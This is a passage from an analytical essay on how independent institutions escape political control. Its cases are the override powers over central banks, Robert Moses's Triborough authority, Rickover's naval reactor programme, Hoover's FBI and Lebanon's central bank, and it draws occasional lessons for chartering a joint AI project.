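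During negotiations over the bill, the Greens, whose votes the government needed, called on it to use the override to force interest rates down, as critics of the power fear could happen. AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* reported that Labor refused but agreed to keep the power, and parliament passed the reforms in late 2024. The Reserve Bank held its rate at 4.35% throughout and did not cut it until February 2025. That is only weak evidence that the bank can resist a threat, because the government had already refused to use the power.

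An earlier decision is stronger evidence. In November 2007 the Reserve Bank raised its rate less than three weeks before a general election, which the government lost. If the existence of an override were enough to make a central bank give in to the government, it should have prevented that rise. The override could still have smaller effects, such as delaying a rise by a month, and outsiders would have little chance of detecting them.

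The power to issue a directive also doesn't stop governments from using quieter methods. Canada's Liberals campaigned in 1993 against the tight monetary policy of Governor John Crow. Once in office, rather than issue a directive, they waited a few months for his term to end and appointed his deputy. This fits the finding by Ioannidou and colleagues that governments use appointments to take back control they have given up by law.

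The British and Canadian designs differ most in when a government may overrule the bank. Britain allows it only in extreme circumstances, which makes the power a weak threat in an ordinary dispute. It also lets a chancellor complain about an ordinary rate rise and truthfully say that the law leaves no way to stop it. A Canadian minister can issue a directive in any disagreement over monetary policy and so lacks that excuse, but the bank is more exposed to government pressure. Anyone drafting an override, for a central bank or for a joint AI project, has to choose between these risks. Canada's design looks better where publishing a directive would hurt the government. The British requirement of a vote in both Houses is more valuable where a government could gain votes by overruling an unpopular bank.

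## The Triborough authority: toll income and bond contracts that put a builder beyond reach

An override is useful only if the government hasn't promised someone else never to use it. New York State made such promises to lenders to the Triborough authority, which Robert Moses ran from 1934 to 1968. The legislature had created the authority to finish one bridge and expected it to be dissolved once tolls had paid for the work.

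### Why New York used authorities

A public authority is a corporation that a legislature creates for a particular job, such as building and running a bridge. It borrows in its own name and repays its lenders from what it charges users. New York wanted such bodies partly because its constitution limits the state's own borrowing. *A Short Constitutional History of Entities Commonly Known as Authorities* (Quirk and Wein, 1971) traces the limits to the canal and railway boom that followed the success of the Erie Canal. The state borrowed for lesser canals and lent its credit to railway companies, and by the 1840s it owed $38 million. In 1841 it got $16,100 for two railways that had been its security for $515,000 of debt. A new constitution in 1846 made most state borrowing depend on a referendum.

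An authority's debts are not legally the state's, so it can borrow without a referendum. Quirk and Wein call authorities "debt-evading devices". Supporters could also point out that a corporation with its own income can hire engineers and sign long contracts without waiting for a yearly budget, and that drivers, rather than taxpayers, pay for the bridge. Voters gave up their say over the debt, but they could expect the authority to close once it had repaid its bonds.

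### How the end kept moving

The city broke ground for the Triborough Bridge on 25 October 1929, during the stock market crash, and work soon stalled. In 1933 the legislature gave the job to a three-member authority. NYC Municipal Archives' *Uniting the Boroughs* describes the bridge as a "self-liquidating project", whose tolls would end once they had covered its cost. The federal government gave the authority $9 million and lent it $35 million. The bridge cost $60.3 million and opened on 11 July 1936 with a 25-cent toll, according to VCU Libraries' *Triborough Bridge Dedication 1936*.

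Toll income now had to repay $35 million of bonds. But in January 1937 Governor Herbert Lehman signed a bill that gave the authority a second bridge, the Bronx-Whitestone, and new financing (New York Herald Tribune's *Lehman Signs Bill Unifying Bridge Projects*, 1937). Kermit Project's *Bronx New Deal* quotes Moses as saying that the authority replaced the entire $35 million with a new issue of $53 million. The extra $18 million was close to the new bridge's cost of less than $20 million.

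Caro draws attention to a sentence that Moses wrote into the law in these years, which still appears in the New York State Senate's *Bonds of the authority* (2014). It lets the authority replace old bonds with new ones "whether the bonds to be refunded have or have not matured", and borrow for its other purposes in the same issue. The clause on the authority's lifespan, in the New York State Senate's *Triborough bridge and tunnel authority*, lets it exist for five years and then until it has met all its liabilities. Together the clauses let the authority put off its own end indefinitely by borrowing again before it had repaid the last loan, though neither looks alarming alone.

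It could keep doing so because lenders will lend a large sum against a small, steady surplus. Over thirty years, each $1 million of yearly surplus supports about $17 million of debt at 4% interest and about $22 million at 2%. Interest rates fell after 1937, and traffic on the Whitestone bridge exceeded forecasts.

In March 1945 the Triborough Bridge Authority (1945) announced a $110 million bond issue at 2% and 2¼%, the largest sale of revenue bonds up to that time. The proceeds would retire older bonds and pay for improvements, and tolls from five bridges would repay the new debt. The authority kept the final repayment date at 1980 and promised to use the interest savings to clear the debt as early as possible. It had not openly given up on an end date for its debt, but the law allowed its next bond issue to run past 1980.

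Triborough gained more tolls by absorbing the city's parkway authority in 1940 and its tunnel authority in 1946, according to the statute's history as reprinted by the MTA (2021). Tolls from Triborough's bridges could not be used to repay the tunnel authority's old bonds, nor tunnel tolls to repay Triborough's. This limit was meant to protect existing lenders and did not apply to bonds issued after the merger, even those that replaced old ones, so refinancing removed the separation.

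The Port Authority, which New York and New Jersey own jointly, used this method before Moses did. By 1931 it was using the Holland Tunnel's surplus to support weaker projects, according to a court exhibit published by Lone Dissent, an archive of Supreme Court papers.

### Promises that a later legislature could not break

Triborough's board could write the level of its tolls, the use of its revenue and limits on further borrowing into its agreements with bondholders. The state promised to leave the authority's tolls alone and not to allow competition. Until the authority has repaid the relevant bonds, nobody may build another road crossing of the East River except between the Queensboro Bridge, near 59th Street, and about 73rd Street (Public.Law, *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563*).

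Such promises are hard to break because the US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. The clearest test involved the Port Authority. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised its lenders that pledged tolls would not pay for most railway purposes. New Jersey repealed the promise on 30 April 1974, and a trustee for bondholders sued the same day, according to Justia's *United States Trust Company v. State*. The Supreme Court ruled for the bondholders in 1977, four to three. Another lawsuit, reported by Justia, challenged on the same grounds a 1973 law that gave New Jersey's governor a veto over a highway authority. Founders who want an override should therefore put it in the charter before the body borrows anything, so that lenders can account for it in their price.

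New York could lawfully end its promises to Triborough's lenders by paying them off. Under the New York State Senate's *Redemption of bonds* (2014), the state or the city could supply the money and require the authority to redeem its bonds. For bonds issued before 1939, this right began in January 1947, at 105% of face value. Redeeming the $53 million issue of 1937 would have cost about $56 million. But Triborough seems to have replaced those bonds long before 1947, since they paid 4% and the bonds retired in 1945 paid at most 3¼%. For newer bonds, the state could use the right only on the terms in the bonds, which Triborough's board had written.

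A few words in a statute can determine whether a legislature can close an authority that still has debts. New York State Senate's *Termination of the authority* (2014) concerns a different body, which no law can end while it has debts outstanding. New York State Senate's *Corporate existence* (2014) contains almost the same rule for another body, but adds "unless adequate provision has been made for the payment thereof". This exception still protects lenders, but it lets the legislature close the body if it provides for paying the debts.

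### Moses's other offices

Bond contracts protected the authority, but they do not explain why mayors kept Moses in charge of it. The mayor appointed Triborough's three members for six-year terms, so several mayors could have let Moses's term run out. But at his peak he held twelve posts at once, including city parks commissioner, head of the state parks council and coordinator of the city's construction, so a mayor who dropped him from one would still have had to deal with him in the others. Triborough's statute makes such combinations easier by providing that no state or city official forfeits another office by joining its board.

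In 1935 federal officials tried to make Moses give up one of his two posts. He had run for governor against Lehman the year before and had insulted the New Deal throughout the campaign. In January Harold Ickes, who controlled federal public works money, barred funding for city projects whose heads held another municipal job. According to the NYC Municipal Archives, the order reportedly applied to only two people, one of them Moses, but threatened $300 million of work in New York. Mayor Fiorello La Guardia tried to comply, but Moses would not give up either post. La Guardia and Roosevelt then agreed that the order would cover only people appointed after it.

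Caro stresses Moses's popularity, but the sanction was also a problem, because Ickes could punish Moses only by stopping work that employed thousands of people during the Depression. Washington successfully used a narrower power in 1939, when Moses wanted to build a bridge from Brooklyn to the southern tip of Manhattan. The War Department refused permission, and the city got a tunnel instead. Refusing one permit had little downside for Washington, since it did not have to stop any other project.

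### The same income, a different bargain

| Question | Triborough under Moses | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | State law lists the projects; the authority chooses among them and lobbies for more | Congress, in general words |
| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | The mayor appoints three members for six years and can remove one only on charges | The president and Senate appoint seven governors for fourteen years, with removal "for cause"; regional banks choose their presidents |
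| Who controls the money? | The authority keeps its tolls and borrows against them | The Fed lives on its earnings and pays its profits to the Treasury |
| Who can inspect? | Hardly anyone, since courts treated its records as private | Congress and, except on monetary policy, its auditors |
| Who can overrule? | Nobody, where a bond contract covers the decision | Nobody, short of a new law |
| Who can change or end the charter? | The legislature, within its promises to bondholders | Congress, by an ordinary law |

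How Triborough used its surplus explains its escape from control better than its independent income or the length of Moses's term does. The Fed also has an independent income, and its governors' terms are more than twice as long as Moses's was. But the Fed's surplus goes to the Treasury, so the Fed gains nothing for itself from a profitable year. Triborough could spend its surplus on a new bridge, which brought more tolls and more contracts to hand out.

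The two institutions also had different purposes. Monetary policy has no completion date, so Congress had reason to create a lasting institution with lasting supervision. New York's legislature had expected Triborough to be temporary, which may be why it gave less thought to who would supervise it after thirty years.

Moses also dominated his three-member board, whereas a Fed chair can lose a vote to people whom somebody else appointed. He had a dozen other jobs, while the Federal Reserve Act requires governors to devote their entire time to the Board.

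The lack of disclosure probably mattered as much as the surplus, because officials who wanted to lower tolls or spend the money on subways could not see how much Triborough had left after paying its lenders.

### Did the insulation get things built?

Moses's defenders can point to how quickly the authority built. An engineer had proposed the Triborough Bridge in 1916, and seventeen years later the city had made little progress on it. The authority opened it within about three years of its creation. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge opened on 29 April 1939, ahead of schedule and little more than two years after Lehman signed the bill. Moses wrote that the job was "relatively free from government red tape and obstructions".

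The authority built quickly, but it is less clear that insulation was the reason. The Triborough project had stalled because the city ran out of money in the Depression, and $44 million of federal grants and loans solved that problem. Freedom to hire, design and sign contracts presumably helped as well. None of this required the authority to keep its surplus permanently or to close its records. The legislature voted separately on the Whitestone bridge in 1937, and the bridge still opened early.

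Historians have challenged Caro on a different point. Kenneth Jackson, who co-edited the volume on Moses and the modern city, argues that other American cities built expressways through neighbourhoods and cleared slums without someone like Moses, often with the same federal money. He also thinks New York would have fared worse in later decades without what Moses built. If Jackson is right, many of the projects Caro condemns are poor evidence of escaped control, because elected governments elsewhere chose the same kinds of projects. His objection does much less to weaken Caro's account of how the authority worked, since the refinancing power and the promises to lenders are still in the statute book.

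### How the state got the surplus back

Governor Nelson Rockefeller wanted Triborough's tolls to support public transport. In 1967 the legislature voted to put the authority under a regional transport body, now the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), from 1 March 1968. The MTA's board became Triborough's board, and Moses lost the chair.

Bondholders had grounds to fight the merger in court, but their trustee was Chase Manhattan Bank, headed by the governor's brother David. In Caro's account, the two brothers settled the matter between them, which other governors could not have counted on.

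The state regained control without repaying the bonds. It left the authority and its contracts in place, but took over its board and any money left after the authority had paid its lenders. The New York State Senate's *Transfer and receipt of surplus funds* sets out how the MTA divides the operating surplus. In the basic formula, city transit gets the first $24 million and half of the rest, and the commuter railways get the remainder. A surplus of $100 million would give city transit $62 million and the railways $38 million.

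The tolls never ended, and in 2023 they brought in about $2.4 billion, while the crossings cost roughly $600 million to run. The authority's legal existence now also depends on MTA bonds that its revenue helps to repay, which makes its end even more distant. But an elected governor and legislature now have far more say over where the money goes.

### The laws of 2005 and 2009

The merger dealt with only one of New York's many authorities. Vickers (2009), in *Interpreting the Public Authorities Accountability Act of 2005*, found estimates of their number ranging from fewer than 300 to more than 1,000. In 2004 the state comptroller reported on improper dealings at poorly supervised authorities, and Governor George Pataki appointed a reform commission. The Public Authorities Accountability Act of 2005 strengthened the rules on budgets, annual reports and audits, and led to an Authorities Budget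 Office, which began work in January 2006.

State authorities must now send their budgets to the governor, senior legislators and the Budget Office at least ninety days before the financial year starts. But Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 2801* specifies that the recipients get them "for their information", so this duty doesn't give legislators a vote on the budgets. The 2005 act also barred board members from serving as an authority's chief executive. Triborough is an exception because its own statute makes the chair chief executive regardless of other laws.

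Many people thought the earlier act too weak, and on 11 December 2009 Governor David Paterson signed the Public Authorities Reform Act. According to Perkins (2009), in *Senator Perkins Announces the Benefits of the Public Authorities Reform Bill*, the new act put board members under a fiduciary duty and, with some exceptions, stopped authorities from creating subsidiaries without the legislature's approval. The New York State Senate's *Statement on the Public Authorities Reform Act of 2009* adds that the act made the Budget Office independent, gave that office power to enforce reporting, and let the comptroller review contracts worth more than $1 million.

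These rules address some of what went wrong under Moses. Contract review makes it harder to buy political support with public work, and the limit on subsidiaries makes it harder for an authority to expand on its own. Neither act took away Triborough's power to replace old bonds with new ones.

A newsletter from Richard Brodsky, the bill's co-author, announced that the act had reformed authorities' operations "forever" (New York State Assembly, 2010). The Budget Office's own figures, which its director gave to legislators in February 2026, are less encouraging (Norkin, *Testimony of Joshua Norkin Director of the Authorities Budget Office*, 2026).

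| What the office checked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Yearly reporting by just over 600 authorities | 156 did not comply |
| 549 reasons that 16 boards gave for meeting in private, 2023 to mid-2025 | 240 were correct, 145 were not permitted and 155 were too vague |
| Websites of local agencies that grant tax breaks to businesses | 83% of those reviewed lacked key documents on sales tax exemptions |

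About a quarter of authorities therefore break the reporting rules, and the share has hardly changed. Reinvent Albany's *Ninety-Three State/Local Public Authorities Did Not File Any Financial Disclosures* (2023) counted 147 out of 594 that had missed at least one required report, although the two counts may not use the same criteria. Most of the authorities that missed reports in 2023 were local non-profit corporations, so the figures don't show that a body of Triborough's size could hide its accounts today.

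The number of authorities has more than doubled since the office opened. In *20 Years Later*, Norkin (2026) attributes this mainly to corporations that local governments set up to issue tax-exempt debt, and writes that thorough oversight is increasingly difficult. In a March 2026 letter, campaigners asked the state to give the office $5.13 million, partly to modernise its reporting system (Reinvent Albany, *Groups Urge $5.1 Million in Budget Funding for Authorities Budget Office*, 2026). The final state budget provided $4.08 million (Reinvent Albany, 2026).

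The office's strongest power is to have board members suspended after an authority has failed to file annual reports for three years. Norkin told legislators that such authorities were being put on notice that month, twenty years after the office began. When a disclosure rule goes unenforced for that long, the public learns mostly about bodies that were willing to report anyway.

Appointments now provide a more direct check on Triborough. In June 2026 David Mack, a property developer who represented Nassau County on the MTA's board, gave up his bid for another term after state senators made clear they would not support his return (Jefferson, *Big Mack Attack!*, 2026). The MTA's board members also make up Triborough's board, so the senators' opposition kept him off both.

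## The naval reactor programme and the FBI: control lost without legal independence

Hyman Rickover and J. Edgar Hoover had none of the legal protection that Robert Moses had. Rickover, a serving naval officer, ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982. Hoover led the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from 1924 until he died in 1972. Congress approved their budgets every year, and their superiors could lawfully dismiss them. Some of those superiors wanted to, but decided that the consequences would be too serious.

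### One man in two agencies

By law, the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, was responsible for reactor design and safety, while the Navy built and ran the ships. A nuclear submarine needed both agencies, and Rickover arranged to work for both. According to CSBA, a defence think tank, the Navy set up a nuclear power branch at his urging in August 1948, and this pushed the commission into creating a reactor division. The Navy then assigned him to that division while he kept a post in the Navy's Bureau of Ships. TIME's *The Man in Tempo 3* describes him writing letters to himself from one office and answering them from the other.

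Rickover could use the Navy's authority to get his way in the Atomic Energy Commission, and vice versa. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) recounts that in 1949 General Electric agreed to move one of its reactor studies to a laboratory that worked for the commission, which put the study out of reach of a rival design group in the Navy's Bureau of Ships.

The commission's authority later gave Rickover power over the fleet. As a specialist engineer, he could not give orders to officers who commanded ships at sea, but as a commission official he had to make sure that reactor crews were competent. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) explains that Rickover's deputy, William Wegner, used this duty to set up boards of fleet officers, which inspected every nuclear ship at least once a year. Rickover chose every board member and received the boards' reports.

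Answering to two superiors also made Rickover harder to dismiss. In the Naval Historical Foundation's *ADM McKee Oral History Part 2 June 2000* (2014), his successor, Admiral Kinnaird McKee, recalls an unwritten rule that the secretary of defense and the secretary of energy, whose department had inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor work, each needed the other's agreement to fire the director.

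### People and knowledge

Rickover personally interviewed every officer who applied to the programme. Officers had to qualify as engineer officers before they could command a nuclear ship, which meant more examinations and another interview with him. The only exception was for aircraft carriers, whose captains had to be aviators. By 1982 about 40% of the Navy's major combat ships were nuclear-powered, so he had a say in who received many of its most important commands. Duncan writes that the interviews tested whether a candidate could think quickly and answer directly. Edward Beach, a submarine captain who wrote the foreword to Duncan's book, thought Rickover used them only to assert his dominance.

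Rickover also kept his engineers far longer than the Navy kept its officers in one post. When he left, his hundred most senior people had served in the programme for an average of fifteen years. His superiors changed every few years, and few of them could check what he told them.

The dispute over reactor types shows why this mattered. Critics wanted smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors and accused Rickover of blocking them. The people best able to judge the alternatives worked in his office, which studied the main ones and rejected them all in favour of the pressurised-water design it already used. Duncan thinks the office was right, because other navies and most civilian power stations chose the same design. But Rickover had also built the first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, so the civilian industry's choice was not fully independent of his.

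Rickover took care not to have an obvious successor. Beach writes that Rickover got rid of anyone as soon as they looked like an heir. Many people in the Navy also expected his senior engineers to quit if anybody forced him to leave.

### Allies in Congress

The Navy first tried to retire Rickover when its selection boards passed him over for promotion in 1951 and 1952. Under the rules, he would have had to leave in 1953. The Senate, which normally approved the list of new admirals without discussion, held it up because his name was missing. The secretary of the navy then ordered a special board, which promoted him.

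Congress stepped in again when he reached retirement age in January 1964. From then on he needed a new appointment every two years. Any administration could have removed him by letting one lapse, yet he stayed for another eighteen years.

The executive branch lost control of Rickover, while Congress, which also has political authority over the programme, could have regained it but saw no reason to. Legislators admired his results and his thrift, and Beach notes that he treated them with a deference he showed to nobody else. They also relied heavily on his testimony to understand the programme, so it is unclear how soon they would have noticed a good reason to stop protecting him.

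### Did his insulation keep the reactors safe?

By the end of January 1982 the Navy's reactors had run for a combined 2,300 years or more. Duncan reports no reactor accident in that time and no release of radioactivity that harmed public health. His book is an official history, but an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island in 1979 would have been hard to hide. The Navy did lose two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968. The inquiry into the *Thresher* could not determine the immediate cause but found that work in all the shipyards needed urgent improvement.

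Rickover's staff credited much of the programme's success to what they called his shield. He protected them from routine government business, kept experienced people in place and let no one depart from a standard without a technical review and his permission. His inspectors could spend a week in a shipyard tracing one job from the first work order to the final test, and they were not allowed to socialise with the people they inspected.

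This is a good argument for protecting engineers from pressure to cut corners, but a weaker one for keeping one man in charge for three decades. Rickover told President Carter that the programme's discipline came from hiring capable people and holding them accountable. Outside bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also reviewed parts of his work. The Navy has reported no reactor accident since 1982, under directors who serve fixed terms. Rickover's protection probably mattered most at the beginning. If the Navy had retired him in 1953, before its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea, a successor might not have insisted on the same standards.

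### The settlement of 1982

In November 1981 the secretary of the navy, John Lehman, recommended that Rickover retire. Lehman was 39 and Rickover 81, according to TIME's *Newest Sub, Oldest Sailor*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lehman's Navy* calls the struggle a "monumental task" that ended with Rickover insulting Lehman in front of President Reagan. Congress had by then abolished the joint committee on atomic energy, which had been among Rickover's strongest supporters, and this may have made the decision easier.

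Some of the pressure to remove him came from shipbuilders, whose claims for extra payment he had fought and called fraudulent. McKee says they had lobbied several administrations to act against him. His hold on office had therefore also protected taxpayers from contractors.

Before taking over, McKee helped write down how the programme already worked. He wanted Congress to make the text law at once, and supporters attached it to an unrelated bill on returning captured German war art. Lobbyists for defence companies defeated the attempt. Reagan instead issued the text as Executive Order 12344, effective on 1 February 1982, the day McKee took charge.

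The order, published by the Reagan Library (1982), kept one person in charge of both the Navy's and the Energy Department's parts of the programme. It gave that person an eight-year term, which the two secretaries can agree to end early or extend. The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion and may be a civilian.

| Question | Under Rickover | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
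| Who sets the goal? | The Navy and Congress order the ships, and Rickover lobbies for more | The Navy and Congress |
| Who appoints and removes the leader? | Two-year appointments from 1964; by custom, both departments must agree to a dismissal | Both secretaries, with the president's approval, for eight years; both must agree to a dismissal |
| Who controls the money? | Congress, through the budgets of two departments | The same |
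| Who can inspect? | Congress, through hearings; outside safety bodies, for parts of the work | The same |
| Who can overrule? | His superiors in both departments, though they rarely could in practice | The two secretaries |
| Who can change or end the charter? | No single charter exists, and much rests on custom | Congress, by an ordinary law, since 1984 |

The main gain was a date on which the government would have to choose a director again. None of the directors who have left since served much longer than eight years, although the order sets no limit on extensions. The settlement did little about inspection. It also formalised the custom that both secretaries must agree to a dismissal.

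McKee got the order written into law in 1984, so a later president could not simply withdraw it. In his Naval Historical Foundation interview, he said that appointees of President Clinton tried to change parts of the programme and "ran up against the law". He saw the law as protection from mischief, though the appointees it stopped worked for an elected president. Congress re-enacted the rule in December 2025, and the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps the order in force "until changed by law".

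### Hoover's files and the ten-year limit

Hoover's position was legally even weaker than Rickover's. Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone chose him in 1924, as a U.S. Senate report notes. Any later attorney general could have dismissed him, but he stayed for 48 years. In 1964 President Johnson exempted him from compulsory retirement at 70.

The FBI made itself useful to local police forces, which had more influence in Congress than a federal office would have had alone. It ran a national fingerprint collection from 1924, a crime laboratory from 1932 and a training academy for police officers from 1935. Police chiefs who relied on these services had good reason to defend the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover.

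Politicians also had reason to fear Hoover. He kept files in his own office, apart from the bureau's main records, and some contained damaging information about public figures. He did not have to threaten anyone, because politicians who did not know what the files held had to assume they might be damaging. Richard Nixon wanted Hoover to retire, but told aides in October 1971 that he worried Hoover might bring them both down.

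From 1956 to 1971, the FBI ran a secret programme to disrupt political groups it considered dangerous. Its agents sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that appeared to urge him to kill himself. The public learned of the programme only after activists stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971.

Congress responded to Hoover's long tenure with a 1968 law requiring that future directors be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and a 1976 law limiting them to a single ten-year term. Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) argues that Congress meant the term both to stop another Hoover and to discourage presidents from replacing directors for political reasons. But the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director* points out that the statute places no conditions on dismissal. A director's protection from early dismissal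 therefore depends on presidents' restraint.

| Director | In office | How the term ended |
|---|---|---|
| Clarence Kelley | 1973–78 | Retired |
| William Webster | 1978–87 | Left to run the Central Intelligence Agency |
| William Sessions | 1987–93 | President Clinton dismissed him |
| Louis Freeh | 1993–2001 | Resigned |
| Robert Mueller | 2001–13 | Served ten years, plus two that Congress added |
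| James Comey | 2013–17 | President Trump dismissed him |
| Christopher Wray | 2017–25 | Resigned after Trump, about to return to office, chose a replacement |
| Kash Patel | 2025– | In office in November 2026 |

The FBI director's ten-year term has worked well as a maximum. Only Mueller served longer, and he needed a new law and a second Senate confirmation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017* (2018). The term has failed as a minimum, since nobody else has completed it and Trump has now replaced two directors early. It also does not stop a president from installing a loyal director. Fox News' *Kash Patel* (2026) describes Patel as a longtime ally of the president. Patel has also had trouble keeping deputies, and Verbalaitis (2026), in *Keystone Kash's Deputy Flees After Public Humiliation*, reported that a third deputy was about to leave.

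### When nobody else can run the work

Hoover's superiors feared what he might do if they dismissed him, but they could have found someone else to run the bureau. The day after he died, Nixon put an official from outside the FBI in charge, and it kept working. Rickover's superiors had to worry that the reactors would suffer if they dismissed him. A leader in his position can defy his superiors until keeping him would do more harm than losing him. A stronger legal right to dismiss him would not reduce the harm of losing him, but having a capable successor would.

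Rickover's departure did less damage than feared. Two years later, nearly all his senior engineers were still there. But his successor, McKee, had promised not to lower standards or change proven practices, and he thought anything less could have caused serious trouble. The government could therefore replace Rickover more easily than it could have changed his methods.

Rickover's programme had also trained officers who could replace him, whether or not he wanted it to. More than 8,400 officers had passed through it by 1982, and some had risen to senior posts elsewhere in the Navy. McKee had worked in Rickover's office in the 1960s, commanded a nuclear submarine and become a vice admiral. A joint AI project that kept its most important knowledge within one small team would have no such pool of possible successors unless its charter required one.

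Soon after McKee took over, a retired member of Rickover's staff proposed that a group of advisers, with himself as chairman, should oversee the programme. The secretary of energy, who had no technical background, told McKee that he needed some way to have confidence in the work. McKee rejected the idea and told the secretary to find another officer if he did not trust him. This gave the secretary a real choice, because at least one other vice admiral had wanted the job, whereas the same response from Rickover would have been close to a threat.

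## The Banque du Liban: a legally independent central bank that nobody checked

Lebanon's central bank, the Banque du Liban, had in law almost everything that Rickover's programme lacked: a charter, a governing council, and a governor with a six-year term, after which the cabinet could choose someone else. Riad Salameh nonetheless ran the bank for thirty years, from 1993 to 2023, while its accounts hid losses that reached tens of billions of dollars. His case tests whether a good central bank law is enough to keep an independent bank under control.

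### Checks on paper

The 1963 Code of Money and Credit gave the bank two tasks, to keep the currency sound and to look after the banking system. Gaspard (2024), in *Banque du Liban*, ranks its powers among the most extensive of any central bank. Alvarez & Marsal, which later audited the bank, described it as "institutionally, functionally, personally, and financially autonomous".

A seven-member Central Council sets policy. Its members are the governor, four vice-governors and the top civil servant from each of the finance and economy ministries. The code forbids the two civil servants to act as the government's representatives on the council. A government commissioner, based in the finance ministry, receives the council's decisions and can ask the governor to suspend one that looks unlawful. The finance minister then has a few days to respond, after which the decision takes effect.

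| Question | In the code | Under Salameh |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Parliament, in general words | The bank, which from 1997 held the Lebanese lira at about 1,507.5 to the dollar |
| Who appoints and removes the leaders? | The cabinet, for six years, with no limit on renewals; dismissal only for reasons such as incapacity or serious fault | Cabinets renewed his term four times and never dismissed him |
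| Who controls the money? | The bank lives on its own earnings; the Treasury must cover its losses | The bank reported no losses |
| Who can inspect? | The commissioner, the finance minister, parliament and outside auditors | The bank kept its audited accounts unpublished |
| Who can overrule? | The finance minister, on the commissioner's request, if a decision is unlawful | Alvarez & Marsal found no such challenge between 2015 and 2020 |
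| Who can change or end the charter? | Parliament, by an ordinary law | Parliament suspended bank secrecy in December 2020 so that an audit could go ahead |

The entries in the first two columns would be normal for a rich country with low inflation. Cukierman and colleagues had warned that the law governing a central bank can be a poor guide to how the bank behaves, especially in developing countries.

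### Why cabinets kept renewing the appointment

Prime Minister Rafic Hariri chose Salameh in 1993. Salameh had been a banker at Merrill Lynch, where Hariri was a client. Later cabinets, whose leaders agreed on little else, renewed his term in 1999, 2005, 2011 and 2017. The fixed exchange rate kept imports cheap and protected people's savings, and politicians credited him for it. Governments also relied on the central bank to help finance their debt. Gaspard adds that commercial banks and an admiring press supported each renewal.

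Replacing him would also have required a political bargain. By convention the governor is a Maronite Christian, and party leaders divide senior posts among the country's religious communities, so a vacancy could reopen arguments about several other jobs.

Salameh kept his post even after the banks collapsed. In April 2020 Prime Minister Hassan Diab publicly attacked his conduct, but Nabih Berri, the speaker of parliament, opposed dismissing him, and the cabinet did not act. In December 2021 the next prime minister, Najib Mikati, defended keeping Salameh by saying that one does not change officers during a war. Rickover's superiors had also feared the consequences of replacing him, but they were overseeing reactors that worked.

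The same bargaining left the council with only three of its seven members for more than a year. The four vice-governors' terms ended in spring 2019, and the parties could not agree on replacements until June 2020. During that time the banks stopped paying out deposits and the government defaulted on its foreign debt. The politicians, not Salameh, were to blame for these vacancies. But filling the seats sooner might not have helped much, because Alvarez & Marsal found the council "largely ineffective as a governing body" even in the years when it had all its members.

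One commentator quoted by This is Beirut criticizes the focus on the governor's powers, because the code divides decisions among the council, the commissioner and the finance ministry. That reading of the law is fair, but it means several people besides Salameh could have objected and apparently did not.

### What the accounts concealed

Deloitte and Ernst & Young audited the bank's accounts for 2015 to 2018, and KPMG examined a special set for 2019, but the public never saw the results. The bank stopped publishing a profit and loss statement in 2002, and in the official gazette it reported a result of zero for each of the next twenty years.

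The Banque du Liban used two methods to keep losses off its balance sheet. It postponed interest costs by recording them as amounts to be recognised in later years, and it invented income. A central bank makes a real profit, called seigniorage, when it issues a banknote that costs far less to print than its face value. The Banque du Liban claimed similar profits from holding Treasury bills and from preserving "financial stability". By the end of 2020 it had recorded a total of about $48 billion of seigniorage, with the council's approval. Alvarez & Marsal removed all of it from the adjusted accounts.

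Politicians had a reason not to examine the bank too closely. The Treasury must cover the bank's losses, so a finance minister who exposed them would have had to find the money.

The bank also used Lebanon's bank secrecy law, which mainly protects depositors, as an excuse to conceal its own spending. When the auditors asked who had ultimately received $111 million from a "consulting account", the bank refused to answer, citing the law, though parliament had suspended it for the audit. The governor also chaired the commission that could lift secrecy in money-laundering cases, so an investigator who suspected him needed that commission's help. The ECB, by contrast, had to admit outside fraud investigators after it lost in court.

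### Borrowing dollars at ever higher interest

To hold the exchange rate, the bank had to sell dollars to anyone who brought it lira. In nearly every year from 2011, more dollars left Lebanon than came in, and the bank started borrowing dollars from commercial banks on very generous terms, a policy it called "financial engineering". Gaspard dates the policy's announcement to early 2015, but the large operations began in 2016.

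Suppose a central bank owes $100 and holds $90 in reserve. It pays 6% on its debt, earns 2% on its reserve and spends $5 a year defending the exchange rate. In the first year it pays $6 of interest, earns $1.80 and spends the $5, so it must borrow another $9.20 to keep its reserve at $90. The next year it owes interest on that sum too. After five years it owes about $152 and still has only $90, though it can pay everyone on time until new deposits stop.

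The Banque du Liban's actual position worsened faster than this. It paid about 5.5% on dollar deposits at first and 13% by the summer of 2019, while a standard international rate averaged 1.6% over the period.

| At year end, in billions of dollars | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-currency reserves | 35.8 | 38.6 | 24.9 |
| Foreign-currency debts | 41.3 | 63.9 | 84.6 |
| The bank's own capital, as it reported | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
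| The bank's own capital, as Alvarez & Marsal adjusted it | −15.0 | −25.9 | −39.0 |

The commercial banks joined in willingly. The International Monetary Fund estimated that they made more than $5 billion from these operations in the second half of 2016 alone. They moved their customers' dollars from accounts abroad to the central bank, and by September 2019 they had only $7 abroad for every $100 of dollar deposits. Regulators usually limit a bank's lending to one borrower to 15% or 25% of its capital, but Lebanese banks had lent the central bank about 440% of theirs in dollars alone. A separate commission supervised these banks and could order them to correct such risks, but it did not stop them.

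Concealment can't fully explain the failure of oversight, because some warning signs were public. The Fund published its estimate in early 2017, and the cabinet gave Salameh his fifth term that May.

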